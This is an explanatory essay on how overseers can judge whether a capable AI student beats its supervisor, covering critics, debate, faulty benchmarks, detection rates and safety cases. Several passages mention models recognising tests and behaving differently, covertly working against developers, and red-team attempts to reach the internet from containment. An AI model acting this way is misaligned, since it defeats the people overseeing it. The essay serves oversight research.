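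The main theorem considers a learner that tries to fit some labelled items while keeping its answers as coherent as possible, as measured by a model. The theorem's guarantee for the learner's accuracy is strongest when that model's expectations are as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available choice, because it has learned from so much data. On this account, the supervision comes from the text on which the model trained. That fits the failure with the poems, since that text would give the model no reason to favour poems about the sun.

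The theorem is about maximising a lower bound for unlucky cases, so another method might do better in ordinary ones, and the researchers haven't compared coherence with the alternatives. The theorem also assumes some labelled items. The researchers conjecture that maximising coherence alone works equally well under suitable conditions, and they give an informal argument for this. An overseer would also need labels to find out how close a model's expectations are to the truth on a new task.

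### Models trained to agree with themselves

A model that learns from its own answers can also settle on consistent but wrong answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that without the rule against contradictions, the search on chatbot replies almost always gave every item the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, so the risk depends on the task.

Qiu and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they had a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answer 100 school mathematics problems repeatedly, each time showing it some of its own earlier answers. In early runs, the model sometimes got stuck on a narrow set of answers. They suspect that it had drifted towards answers with high coherence and low accuracy. To steady it, they drew half of the new answers from the model in its original state.

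With that change, and in the best of four settings, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. On 200 problems that the model hadn't worked on, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. These are real gains without labels. Accuracy fluctuated between rounds, and the best round of each run averaged 46%, but the researchers needed the answers to identify that round. It came at around round 20 on average, as it would if it were equally likely to fall anywhere in the 40 rounds, so an overseer without labels would have had little idea when to stop.

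Some training of this kind has little effect on accuracy. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained six models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters, each on all its own answers to short factual questions, right or wrong, as a comparison for their main experiment. The share of wrong answers hardly changed. For Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, it went from 44.5% to 46.1%.

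Asaria and colleagues' main method uses the model's confidence, the average log-probability it gives to the words of its own answer. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one between 73% and 86% of the time, depending on the model. They trained each model to say "I'm not sure" where its confidence had been low and to repeat its own answer where its confidence had been high. After this training, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model answered 38% of the questions and got 16.4% of those wrong. A version that had learned from labels when to abstain, and answered about as often, got 14.9% wrong. They found no statistically detectable difference between the two approaches for any of the six models, but this doesn't prove that the approaches are equally good.

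The training used no labels, but the comparison needed another model, Gemma 2, to judge which answers were correct. Asaria and colleagues also used the labelled version to decide how often their label-free version should abstain. The trained models learned no new facts; they made fewer mistakes because they answered fewer questions.

The method can't catch mistakes that a model makes confidently. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items received wrong answers that were too confident for the method to flag. This figure must use a more lenient threshold than the comparison, where Llama's 8-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to only about 6% of all questions. Because the training reinforces whatever a model is confident about, the models learned to keep giving these wrong answers.

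## Experiments with critics, and cases where the check was wrong

A model's confidence can't reveal the mistakes it makes confidently, but a critic may notice them. A critic is a person or model that searches the student's answers for flaws and describes each one to the supervisor, who decides whether it is real.

Suppose a program has drawn up a seating plan for a wedding with 200 guests, who have made 500 requests, such as not to sit with a former husband. The bride's mother has no time to check the plan against every request. A critic tells her that Maria and her former husband are both at table 9. She looks at table 9 and at Maria's request, and within a minute she knows that the plan is wrong. The critic did the slow work of finding the error, and she doesn't have to trust the critic because she can check its claim herself.

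### Critics for summaries and computer code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether a critic helps people in this way. The researchers asked workers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of stories and articles. Some workers also saw eight criticisms from a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore. So that some flaws would be known in advance, the researchers had other workers write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record it. These writers later checked who had found the flaw and judged whether the other criticisms were valid.

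| Misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that workers found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that were false alarms | 27% | 29% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critic helped people find more real flaws and hardly changed the share of false alarms. Even with its help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws, and more than a quarter of their criticisms were wrong.

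The model had also written some of the summaries. Workers found no flaw in 46% of these without the critic and in 22% with it. Some of the extra criticisms may have been invalid, but whether workers found a flaw clearly depended on how hard they had looked.

In that part of the experiment, the same model was both writer and critic. This can work because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. On artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers or putting words in alphabetical order, the pattern was less clear, and Saunders and colleagues see no strong reason to think it is fundamental. They also found signs that models can tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain what is wrong with it, which leaves the supervisor with nothing to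 verify.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Other contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language, then reviewed the programs, spending about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write criticism, caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did.

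CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist than contractors working alone did. When contractors edited its reviews, the number of imaginary bugs fell between the two. McAleese and colleagues could make the critic list more problems or fewer, and longer lists contained more real bugs and more imaginary ones. They don't know which balance is best. A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, since a critic that calls every line faulty will catch every bug.

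The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a contractor who read the criticism substantially lowered the rating. In a separate trial without criticisms, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a rating that low 6% of the time.

This is good evidence that people overlook serious problems, but the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so part of the difference may come from which answers it flagged rather than from what its criticisms helped people see. There was also no answer key, so a false criticism that persuaded the contractor would have counted as a success. In the other 76% of cases, the criticism didn't lead to a much lower rating.

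In another experiment, the researchers did have an answer key, because they used difficult problems from programming competitions, with tests that show which solutions work. Contractors saw one correct and one incorrect solution and had 20 minutes to say which was which, without running the code. An early version of the critic gave them no significant help. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that people would struggle to tell apart, and a critic with a single attempt couldn't spot the errors that remained. An overseer of a very capable student may face the same difficulty, because the student has already avoided the obvious errors.

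By 2026, critics could examine whole software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company used them to look for faults in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for testing models. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before looking at the AI's analysis.

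The engineers judged 249 of the 286 flagged tasks to be broken, which would make 13% of the filter's flags false alarms. The researcher and the agents judged only 200 to be broken, which would raise that share to 30%. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so we don't know what share of the broken tasks the filter missed.

The agents were most lenient towards tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Such tests hide a student's mistakes, so a supervisor who relied on the agents alone would probably overestimate the student.

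### Errors that neither side can find

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a person who couldn't answer it alone decides which has made the better case. The hope is that whenever one debater makes a false claim, the other will point it out. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a trial of this idea on physics questions, with people as the debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where it was, which they called an obfuscated argument.

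Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Computers can quickly show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published what those are. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to persuade a judge that it has no smaller factors. She picks some number X of a suitable size and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X, apart from possibly itself.
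3. So it has no smaller factors.

Both debaters know that at least one of the first two claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can split each claim into thousands of claims about narrower ranges. Almost all of these will be true, so the judge can check a few dozen without finding a mistake.

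The honest debater also has a long argument, a proof that the method for detecting such products is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain an error, although she can't say where. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains an error but hasn't located it.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is wrong. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, she has a 98% chance of finding no error. With a flawless argument the chance is 100%, so finding no error hardly helps her tell whether the argument is flawed. Her check would be much more informative if the argument could fail only when many steps were wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, the chance that 20 checks missed them all would be less than one in a thousand. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on a debate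 only when the argument is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter.

They don't think RSA-2048 would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that an error in a short proof is far easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find an error means more than failing to find the factors. A failed search is evidence of correctness only to the extent that it would probably have found an error if there were one.

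The physics questions were harder. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater looks for a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends the claim by finding another claim of the same kind. After many rounds, some of her claims are probably false, but neither she nor her opponent knows which.

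Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. Two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask.

This matters for an overseer because a capable student may know something without being able to explain it in steps people can follow. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a calculation that is short in a form an AI can judge may be too long for the AI to write out in a form people can judge. A debate can then explore only a small part of the long version, using the short one as a guide. The natural ways of dividing up the problem allow obfuscated arguments.

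In prover-estimator debate, which researchers proposed in 2025, the second debater no longer has to locate the error. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give both claims middling probabilities. To show that one should be higher, the prover would need to know which range has no factors, and it knows no more about this than the estimator does.

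The protocol is harder on some honest provers. Suppose an honest argument needs 100 claims, all of them true, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is about 37%, so the conclusion looks doubtful. To defend it, the prover would have to convince the judge that 99% should have been 100%, a difference too small for most judges to settle.

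The theorem behind the protocol therefore assumes that the honest side has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities wouldn't change the conclusion. It also assumes that the judge decides the smallest claims correctly. Under these assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. But the theorem doesn't show that training will produce such debaters, or that what a student knows about law or medicine will usually fit into a stable argument.

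### Tests that reject correct answers

The aunt was certain that her nephew had mislabelled a death cap once she saw the sac at the base of its stem. Caesar's mushroom, an edible relative of the death cap, also has a sac, so if she treats the sac alone as proof, she will record a mistake every time he correctly calls a Caesar's mushroom edible.

Some benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, contain the same error on a large scale. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair a fault in a real program from a written description. Tests that the model can't see then check the repair. The benchmark's makers started with 1,699 tasks, had three experts review each one, and kept 500. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the tests reject correct repairs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier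 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in an even larger share of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that a program marks against an answer key.

| Benchmark | Problems reviewed | How the reviewers chose them | Problems with faults | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts | 82 (59.4% of the 138) | At least 16% |
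| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 public tasks | An automated filter flagged them | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | No selection | 147 | 42% |

The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified applies only to the 138 tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely, so it can't be extended to the other 362. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team checked every fault they reported. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the faulty FrontierMath problems and removed the other 12.

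In about a third of the 138 tasks, the tests require details that a correct repair doesn't need. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs so that it takes account of type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a program expects. The tests try to load a function called "get_annotation" because the original programmer's repair included one. The task description doesn't mention it, so a working repair fails if it lacks a function with that name.

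In almost a fifth of the tasks, the tests check for things the description doesn't ask for. In one task, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The description mentions only one, but the tests check for all three fixes. Models often made the fix the description asked for and still failed the tests.

A model can still pass such tests if it remembers the original repair. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting. A faulty test can therefore reverse a comparison by failing a model that solved the problem and passing one that had seen the answer.

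Scores on SWE-bench Pro also can't be right as they stand. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, at most 72.6% are sound, and at least 7.7 of the 80.3 percentage points must come from broken tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation after this audit.

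### How FrontierMath's errors went unnoticed

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, had expected far fewer errors in FrontierMath. When it released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

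That assumption supported a conclusion about what models couldn't do. Across all the attempts Epoch had collected on the three easier tiers, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch estimated that unlimited attempts would raise that figure to at most 70%. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to errors in the benchmark and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models' ability.

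Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the total was 42%. Errors could therefore account for all of the 30% of problems that had seemed too hard for the models, although the models may have solved some of the faulty problems.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed much the same. The old version had therefore ranked the models fairly well but overstated how often each was wrong.

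A smaller correction shows that a faulty answer check harms the strongest models most. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in the program that marked one of the hardest problems. Epoch marked the old answers again and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, then among OpenAI's strongest models, had been right. The fault had not lowered weaker models' scores, because they had got the problem wrong anyway.

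OpenAI and Epoch both used AI to find faults in these benchmarks. If the AI reviewers share a misconception with the models under test, they may report a correct answer key as faulty, and the "correction" would make the models' mistake the official answer. People made the final decisions in both cases, which reduces this risk. But experts had also approved the original problems, so their approval of the new ones doesn't guarantee that those are correct.

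### Why faulty checks matter more for better students

A check that wrongly rejects a few correct answers does little harm when the student is poor, because most of the answers it rejects really are wrong. As the student improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the check to catch, but it gives more correct answers for the check to reject. Suppose a verifier rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, and the student answers 1,000 questions:

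| Student's error rate | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that are unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 | 30 | 9% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 54% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 86% |

The verifier is equally good in every row, but its rejections are mostly right for the weakest student and mostly wrong for the strongest. An overseer who sees 58 rejections for the strongest student might conclude that the student is wrong about 6% of the time or more, when its true error rate is 1%.

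Having a second verifier check each rejected answer can help. For the student with a 5% error rate, suppose the second verifier is as good as the first and its errors are unrelated. Of the 88 rejected answers, it would also reject about 32 of the 40 wrong ones, but only two or three of the 48 correct ones. The share of rejections that are unjustified would fall from 54% to about 7%. If both verifiers learned from the same faulty field guide, however, the second would repeat the first one's errors and the share would hardly change.

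A verified mistake is therefore only as sound as the verifier, and the supervisor is a biased verifier of its own disagreements with the student. The aunt misjudges a Caesar's mushroom in the same way when she checks her answer as when she first gave it, so these errors never lead her to reject her own answers and always count against her nephew. Suppose she believes she has verified 101 mistakes of his among their 200 disagreements, which would prove that he is worse than she is. If ten of the 101 were Caesar's mushrooms that he had judged correctly, she has verified only 91. He may then be right about as many as 109 of the 200, which would make him better than his aunt.

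## How much passing the checks should add to a case for trust

Passing every check can't prove that a student model is better than its supervisor, but it may still be a reason to trust the student more. How strong a reason depends on how much more often good students pass than bad ones do.

### Fifty passed checks

Before testing him, the aunt considers three possibilities and gives each a probability:

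- He is better than she is (45%).
- He is worse, and the checks can expose his mistakes, for example because he puts photographs of the same mushroom in different piles (45%).
- He is worse in hidden ways that the checks can't expose, for example because he always judges white caps to be safe (10%).

A bad sorter whose mistakes the checks can expose fails each check with a probability of 5%. Any other sorter fails each one with a probability of 1%, since all sorters slip now and then. The first sorter has a chance of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of passing 50 checks in a row. A better sorter has a chance of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and so does one who is worse in ways the checks can't detect.

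The nephew passes all 50. By Bayes' rule, his aunt multiplies each starting probability by the chance that such a student would pass, and divides by the total:

P(better) = (0.45 × 0.605) / (0.45 × 0.605 + 0.45 × 0.077 + 0.10 × 0.605) ≈ 0.74

| Checks passed in a row | Better | Worse in ways the checks can expose | Worse in hidden ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 35% | 12% |
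| 50 | 74% | 9% | 16% |
| 100 | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| No limit | 82% | 0% | 18% |

The rise from 45% to 74% is large, so the passes are real evidence, but only against mistakes that the checks can expose. A better sorter and one with hidden mistakes pass equally often, so "better" stays 4.5 times as probable as "worse in hidden ways" however many checks he passes. The first column therefore never goes above about 82%. The probability of hidden mistakes also rises, because passing makes the main alternative less likely.

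After 100 passes, more checks of the same kind can add only about one percentage point. A new kind of check can add more. If it could expose half of the hidden ways of being worse, the starting probabilities would be 45%, 50% and 5%, and the limit would rise to 90%.

One failure matters much more than one pass. A failure is five times as likely if the student is worse in ways the checks can expose as otherwise, and it cancels the evidence from about 39 passes. After 49 passes and one failure, the probability that the student is better than its supervisor is about 53%, the same as after ten passes and no failures.

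This calculation assumes the checks are independent. Fifty rewordings of one question would add much less evidence than fifty independent checks. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly results depend on one another when AI agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly. In one collection, 40 attempts at a task carried about as much information as two independent attempts, because the agents tend to all fail a hard task and all pass an easy one.

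The aunt's starting probabilities matter too, and she may have little to base them on. If she gave 30% to hidden mistakes and 35% to each of the other possibilities, no number of passes could raise the probability of "better" above 54%. She can't learn from the passes which starting probabilities are right, because a better sorter and one with hidden mistakes produce the same record.

Hidden failures happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's staff saw while using a model built for long tasks, and that its existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen.

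A long clean record can become a reason for suspicion. The café's till, which charged the wrong price per cup, passed the addition test more reliably than the waiter who knew the right price. If a sorter with hidden mistakes failed only 0.5% of checks and a better sorter failed 1%, the probability of "better" would rise to about 73% after 80 passes, then fall to 62% after 200. An overseer should therefore ask how often a good student would pass, as well as how often a bad one would.

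### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if it would very probably have exposed a flaw in the claim had there been one. On her account, passing a test supports a claim only to the extent that the test was severe. Popper had also wanted theories to face severe tests, and Mayo made the idea statistical by basing it on how often a test would lead to a wrong conclusion.

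The 50 checks are a fairly severe test of the claim that the nephew is not worse than his aunt in ways they can expose, because if he were, he would have had only an 8% chance of passing. They are a poor test of the claim that he is better than her, because he could be worse in hidden ways and still have a 61% chance of passing.

Mayo does not treat severity as the probability that a claim is true. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) shows how large an error confusing the two can cause. In its example, 200 of 10,000 programs are fault-free. Each program faces a series of tests that a faulty one has only a 5% chance of passing, so a tester might claim "95% confidence" in any program that passes. All 200 fault-free programs pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passed therefore has only a 29% chance of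 being fault-free.

Their general formula for this probability is

P(no faults, given T passes) = p / (p + (1 − q)ᵀ(1 − p))

where p is the probability before testing that the program has no faults, and q is the chance that a single test exposes a faulty program. If p is 10% and q is one in 10,000, then 1,000 passes raise the probability only to about 11%.

Bertolino and Strigini also compare a program by notorious incompetents with one by the best company in the field. After the same few passes, both earn the same level of confidence, but nobody would trust them equally. Whoever decides whether to rely on the student has to judge how plausible hidden mistakes were before the tests, even if p is left out of the calculation. Critics of Bayesian methods can fairly object that an overseer often has no good way to choose p, especially for a student unlike any before it. Reporting how severe the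 tests were separately from starting beliefs about hidden mistakes helps because people who disagree about those beliefs can still agree on what the tests found.

### What a known detection rate adds

The detection rate, s, is the share of a model's errors that a given set of checks would expose. If the nephew gets 10% of the photographs wrong and the checks would expose 40% of his mistakes, they flag about 4% of his answers. In general,

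share of answers flagged = error rate × s

assuming that the aunt verifies every flag, so that none is a false alarm.

Suppose the checks flag none of n answers, chosen at random from those that matter. If the student's error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − es)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × e × s is about 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

student's error rate ≤ 3 / (n × s)

For 1,000 answers without a single flag, the bound depends on the detection rate as follows:

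| Detection rate | Upper bound on the student's error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 0.75% |
| 8% | 3.75% |
| 1.5% | 20% |
| 0.3% or lower | 100% |

If an overseer knows that the supervisor errs on at least 20% of the items, perhaps because it contradicts itself on 40% of its yes/no pairs, a detection rate above 1.5% is enough to certify the student as better. Even checks that miss 98 of every 100 errors would do, because a student that erred as often as this supervisor would make at least 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and the checks would probably catch one or more of them.

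A clean record alone could not certify the student. The extra assumption about s directly limits the student's total number of mistakes, including those it shares with the supervisor, but we can trust this limit only as much as we trust the assumption.

The bound weakens if the checks flag some answers. With one verified mistake, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3. If s is 5%, two verified mistakes in 1,000 answers give an upper bound of about 13%, compared with 6% for none.

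As with the 10,000 programs, 95% confidence doesn't mean that this particular student has a 95% chance of being better.

### Why fewer flags can mean more mistakes

An overseer who doesn't know the detection rates may be tempted to compare the flags directly. Suppose the checks flag 8% of the supervisor's answers and 2% of the student's. The student seems to be four times as accurate, but it may be worse:

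| | Answers flagged | Detection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 8% | 40% | 20% |
| Student | 2% | 8% | 25% |

Comparing the number of flags is misleading because the same checks expose 40% of the supervisor's errors and only about 8% of the student's. A student with a quarter as many flags is better than its supervisor only if the share of its errors that the checks expose is more than a quarter of the supervisor's share, which here means more than 10%.

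The checks probably catch a smaller share of the student's mistakes than of the supervisor's. A tired supervisor makes careless slips that contradict its other answers, while a capable student may apply a mistaken belief consistently. The supervisor may also be unable to verify the student's subtler mistakes because it doesn't understand them.

Training can lower the detection rate further. Suppose a student makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and the checks can expose 100 of them, a detection rate of one-third. The developers train it until it no longer makes 90 of those 100. The checks now flag 10 answers, and an overseer who still assumed the old detection rate would estimate 30 mistakes, or 3%. But the student still makes the 200 mistakes that the checks never exposed, so it makes 210 in all, or 21%. The training has improved the student, but much less than the overseer would estimate,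 and the detection rate has fallen below 5%.

Bertolino and Strigini expect the same thing when programmers repair software. The faults that cause the most frequent failures are found first, so those left after repairs tend to be harder to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites records from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

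Bertolino and Strigini recommend that testers switch to different kinds of test as the old ones stop finding faults. They also recommend monitoring a program's internal workings, because a fault can disturb a calculation without yet producing a wrong output. An overseer could likewise keep some checks out of a student's training, so that their detection rate doesn't fall just because the student has learned to pass them. This may not be enough, since training on one set of checks may also remove the mistakes that a similar set would have exposed.

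### Estimating a detection rate with planted errors

If the overseer plants 100 errors among a student's answers and the checks expose 40, the estimated detection rate is 40%. Workers in OpenAI's experiments with critics looked for planted flaws in this way. The method needs no labels for the student's own answers, but the overseer has to be sure that every planted answer is wrong. Reversing one of the nephew's answers isn't enough, because if he was already wrong, the change corrects him. The aunt can safely plant errors only among mushrooms she knows, and mistakes about those are probably the easiest to spot.

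A small number of planted errors also gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the checks expose 8 of 100, the true detection rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 15%. If the checks flag 2% of a student's answers, its error rate could then be between about 13% and 57%, which could make it better or worse than a supervisor that errs on 20%.

It takes less effort to show that a detection rate exceeds 1.5%. The overseer can be 95% confident of that if the checks expose at least five of 100 planted errors. If the checks also flag none of the student's answers to 1,000 real questions, the overseer can certify the student as better than a supervisor with an error rate of at least 20%. Each step has a 5% risk of misleading the overseer, so the overall confidence is about 90%. The statistics are easy, but the conclusion also depends on the doubtful assumption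 that the checks expose real errors as often as planted ones.

Bertolino and Strigini distrust that assumption for complex software. Testers usually plant a simple fault by changing one place in the program. Many failures of large, mature systems have subtler causes, such as two parts that each work but were written with different assumptions about each other. Two faults that are each obvious alone can also hide each other, so that the program rarely fails when both are present. Planting faults one at a time would miss this interaction.

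They think planted faults may be realistic enough in small programs. Testers can also imitate real faults when they have already found many in a large, buggy program. But for very good software, they would have to imagine faults that nobody has seen. An overseer has the same difficulty with a very capable student, because the student's remaining errors may be unlike any the overseer could invent.

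If real errors are half as easy to expose as planted ones, the real error rate is twice the estimate. The certificate allows for quite a large gap: if the checks expose 30% of many planted errors, the detection rate for real errors could be ten times lower and still be above 1.5%. But this margin doesn't help if the checks expose none of the student's real errors. An overseer can partly guard against this by planting several kinds of error and using the lowest detection rate among them. In the mushroom album, that would mean planting consistent mistakes, such as calling every white-capped species edible, as well as isolated ones.

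The inference is weaker still if a student recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends that developers track whether their models do this.

### Safety cases

An overseer who wants to rely on a student has to combine several kinds of evidence. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

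A safety case concerns harm, which error rates don't measure, so superiority alone can't complete one. But the claim that the student is better can be one step in the argument, and engineers have a useful way of examining such steps. They list the reasons why the claim might be false, which they call defeaters, and try to eliminate each one. For the nephew, the list might begin like this:

| Doubt | Evidence that would reduce it |
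|---|---|
| He makes many mistakes that the checks can expose | No verified mistakes in a large random sample |
| The checks miss nearly all his mistakes | A detection rate measured on errors like his own |
| His aunt makes fewer mistakes than the family thinks | A lower limit on her error rate |
| He will do worse on next autumn's mushrooms | A sample that includes the kinds he will face |

Passing the checks addresses only the first doubt, and passing a thousand more would not address the others. The method also can't eliminate a doubt that nobody has thought of, so eliminating many doubts doesn't show that the claim is very likely to be true.

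### How far failure-free testing can go

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence in critical software people can gain by running it and seeing no failures. Regulators wanted certain aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester began with no opinion about its reliability. Under one standard way of representing such ignorance,

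chance that it runs for another t hours without failing = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the tester would first have to run it for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. Someone who tests it for only 1,000 hours and then expects it to last a million must have more or less believed that before testing.

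Past successes with similar products help less than one might hope. If a method has produced n reliable programs in n attempts, and the tester again began with no opinion, the chance that the next program is also reliable is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The same formula applies if we argue that a new student will probably beat its supervisor because earlier students did so in laboratory trials. If eight out of eight had succeeded, the chance for the ninth would be 90%. But the formula assumes that the ninth is like the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini think people often overestimate such similarity. The assumption is doubtful for a student more capable than any before it. Littlewood and Strigini also find that good records for both the method and the program support somewhat higher confidence than either record alone, but not dramatically higher.

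The claim that a student is better than an ordinary supervisor is much more modest than the claim that it fails only once in a billion hours. To show that an error rate is below 20%, an overseer needs only 14 correct answers in a row, if the items are a random sample and every error would be obvious. The overseer of a capable student mainly lacks the ability to detect errors. If the overseer detects only 8% of them, finding none in 1,000 answers is about as much evidence as finding none in 80 fully checked answers. But where a single mistake could be catastrophic, being better than the supervisor isn't enough, and both the testing time and the detection rate are too low to show more.

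### Safety cases for AI

Proposals for AI safety cases have the same gaps. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues consider an AI research assistant trained by debate. Their argument depends on four claims: that the assistant has become good at debate, that good debating implies that it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. A good record in debates is evidence mostly for the first claim. The fourth reduces how much the others have to guarantee.

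In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Detection rates have the same problem. While engineers can learn about a new aircraft from the faults of older ones, a more capable model may fail in ways that no earlier model did.

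The guidelines cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its actions. They apply only to training, not to the use of a finished model. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants live monitoring to have "high recall", meaning that it should detect a high proportion of harmful or unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage.

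OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the systems that contain them. This resembles planting errors, because the company creates the behaviour it wants its safeguards to stop and can see whether they stop it. It is more realistic than planting simple faults, since the attackers are about as capable as the models under test. But a model told to escape may use different methods from one that tries to escape for its own reasons.

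Outside organisations may help to find problems that a developer's checks miss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether existing safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Such work directly addresses the doubt that remains after a model passes the developer's checks, though outside assessors can also miss the same problems as the developer.

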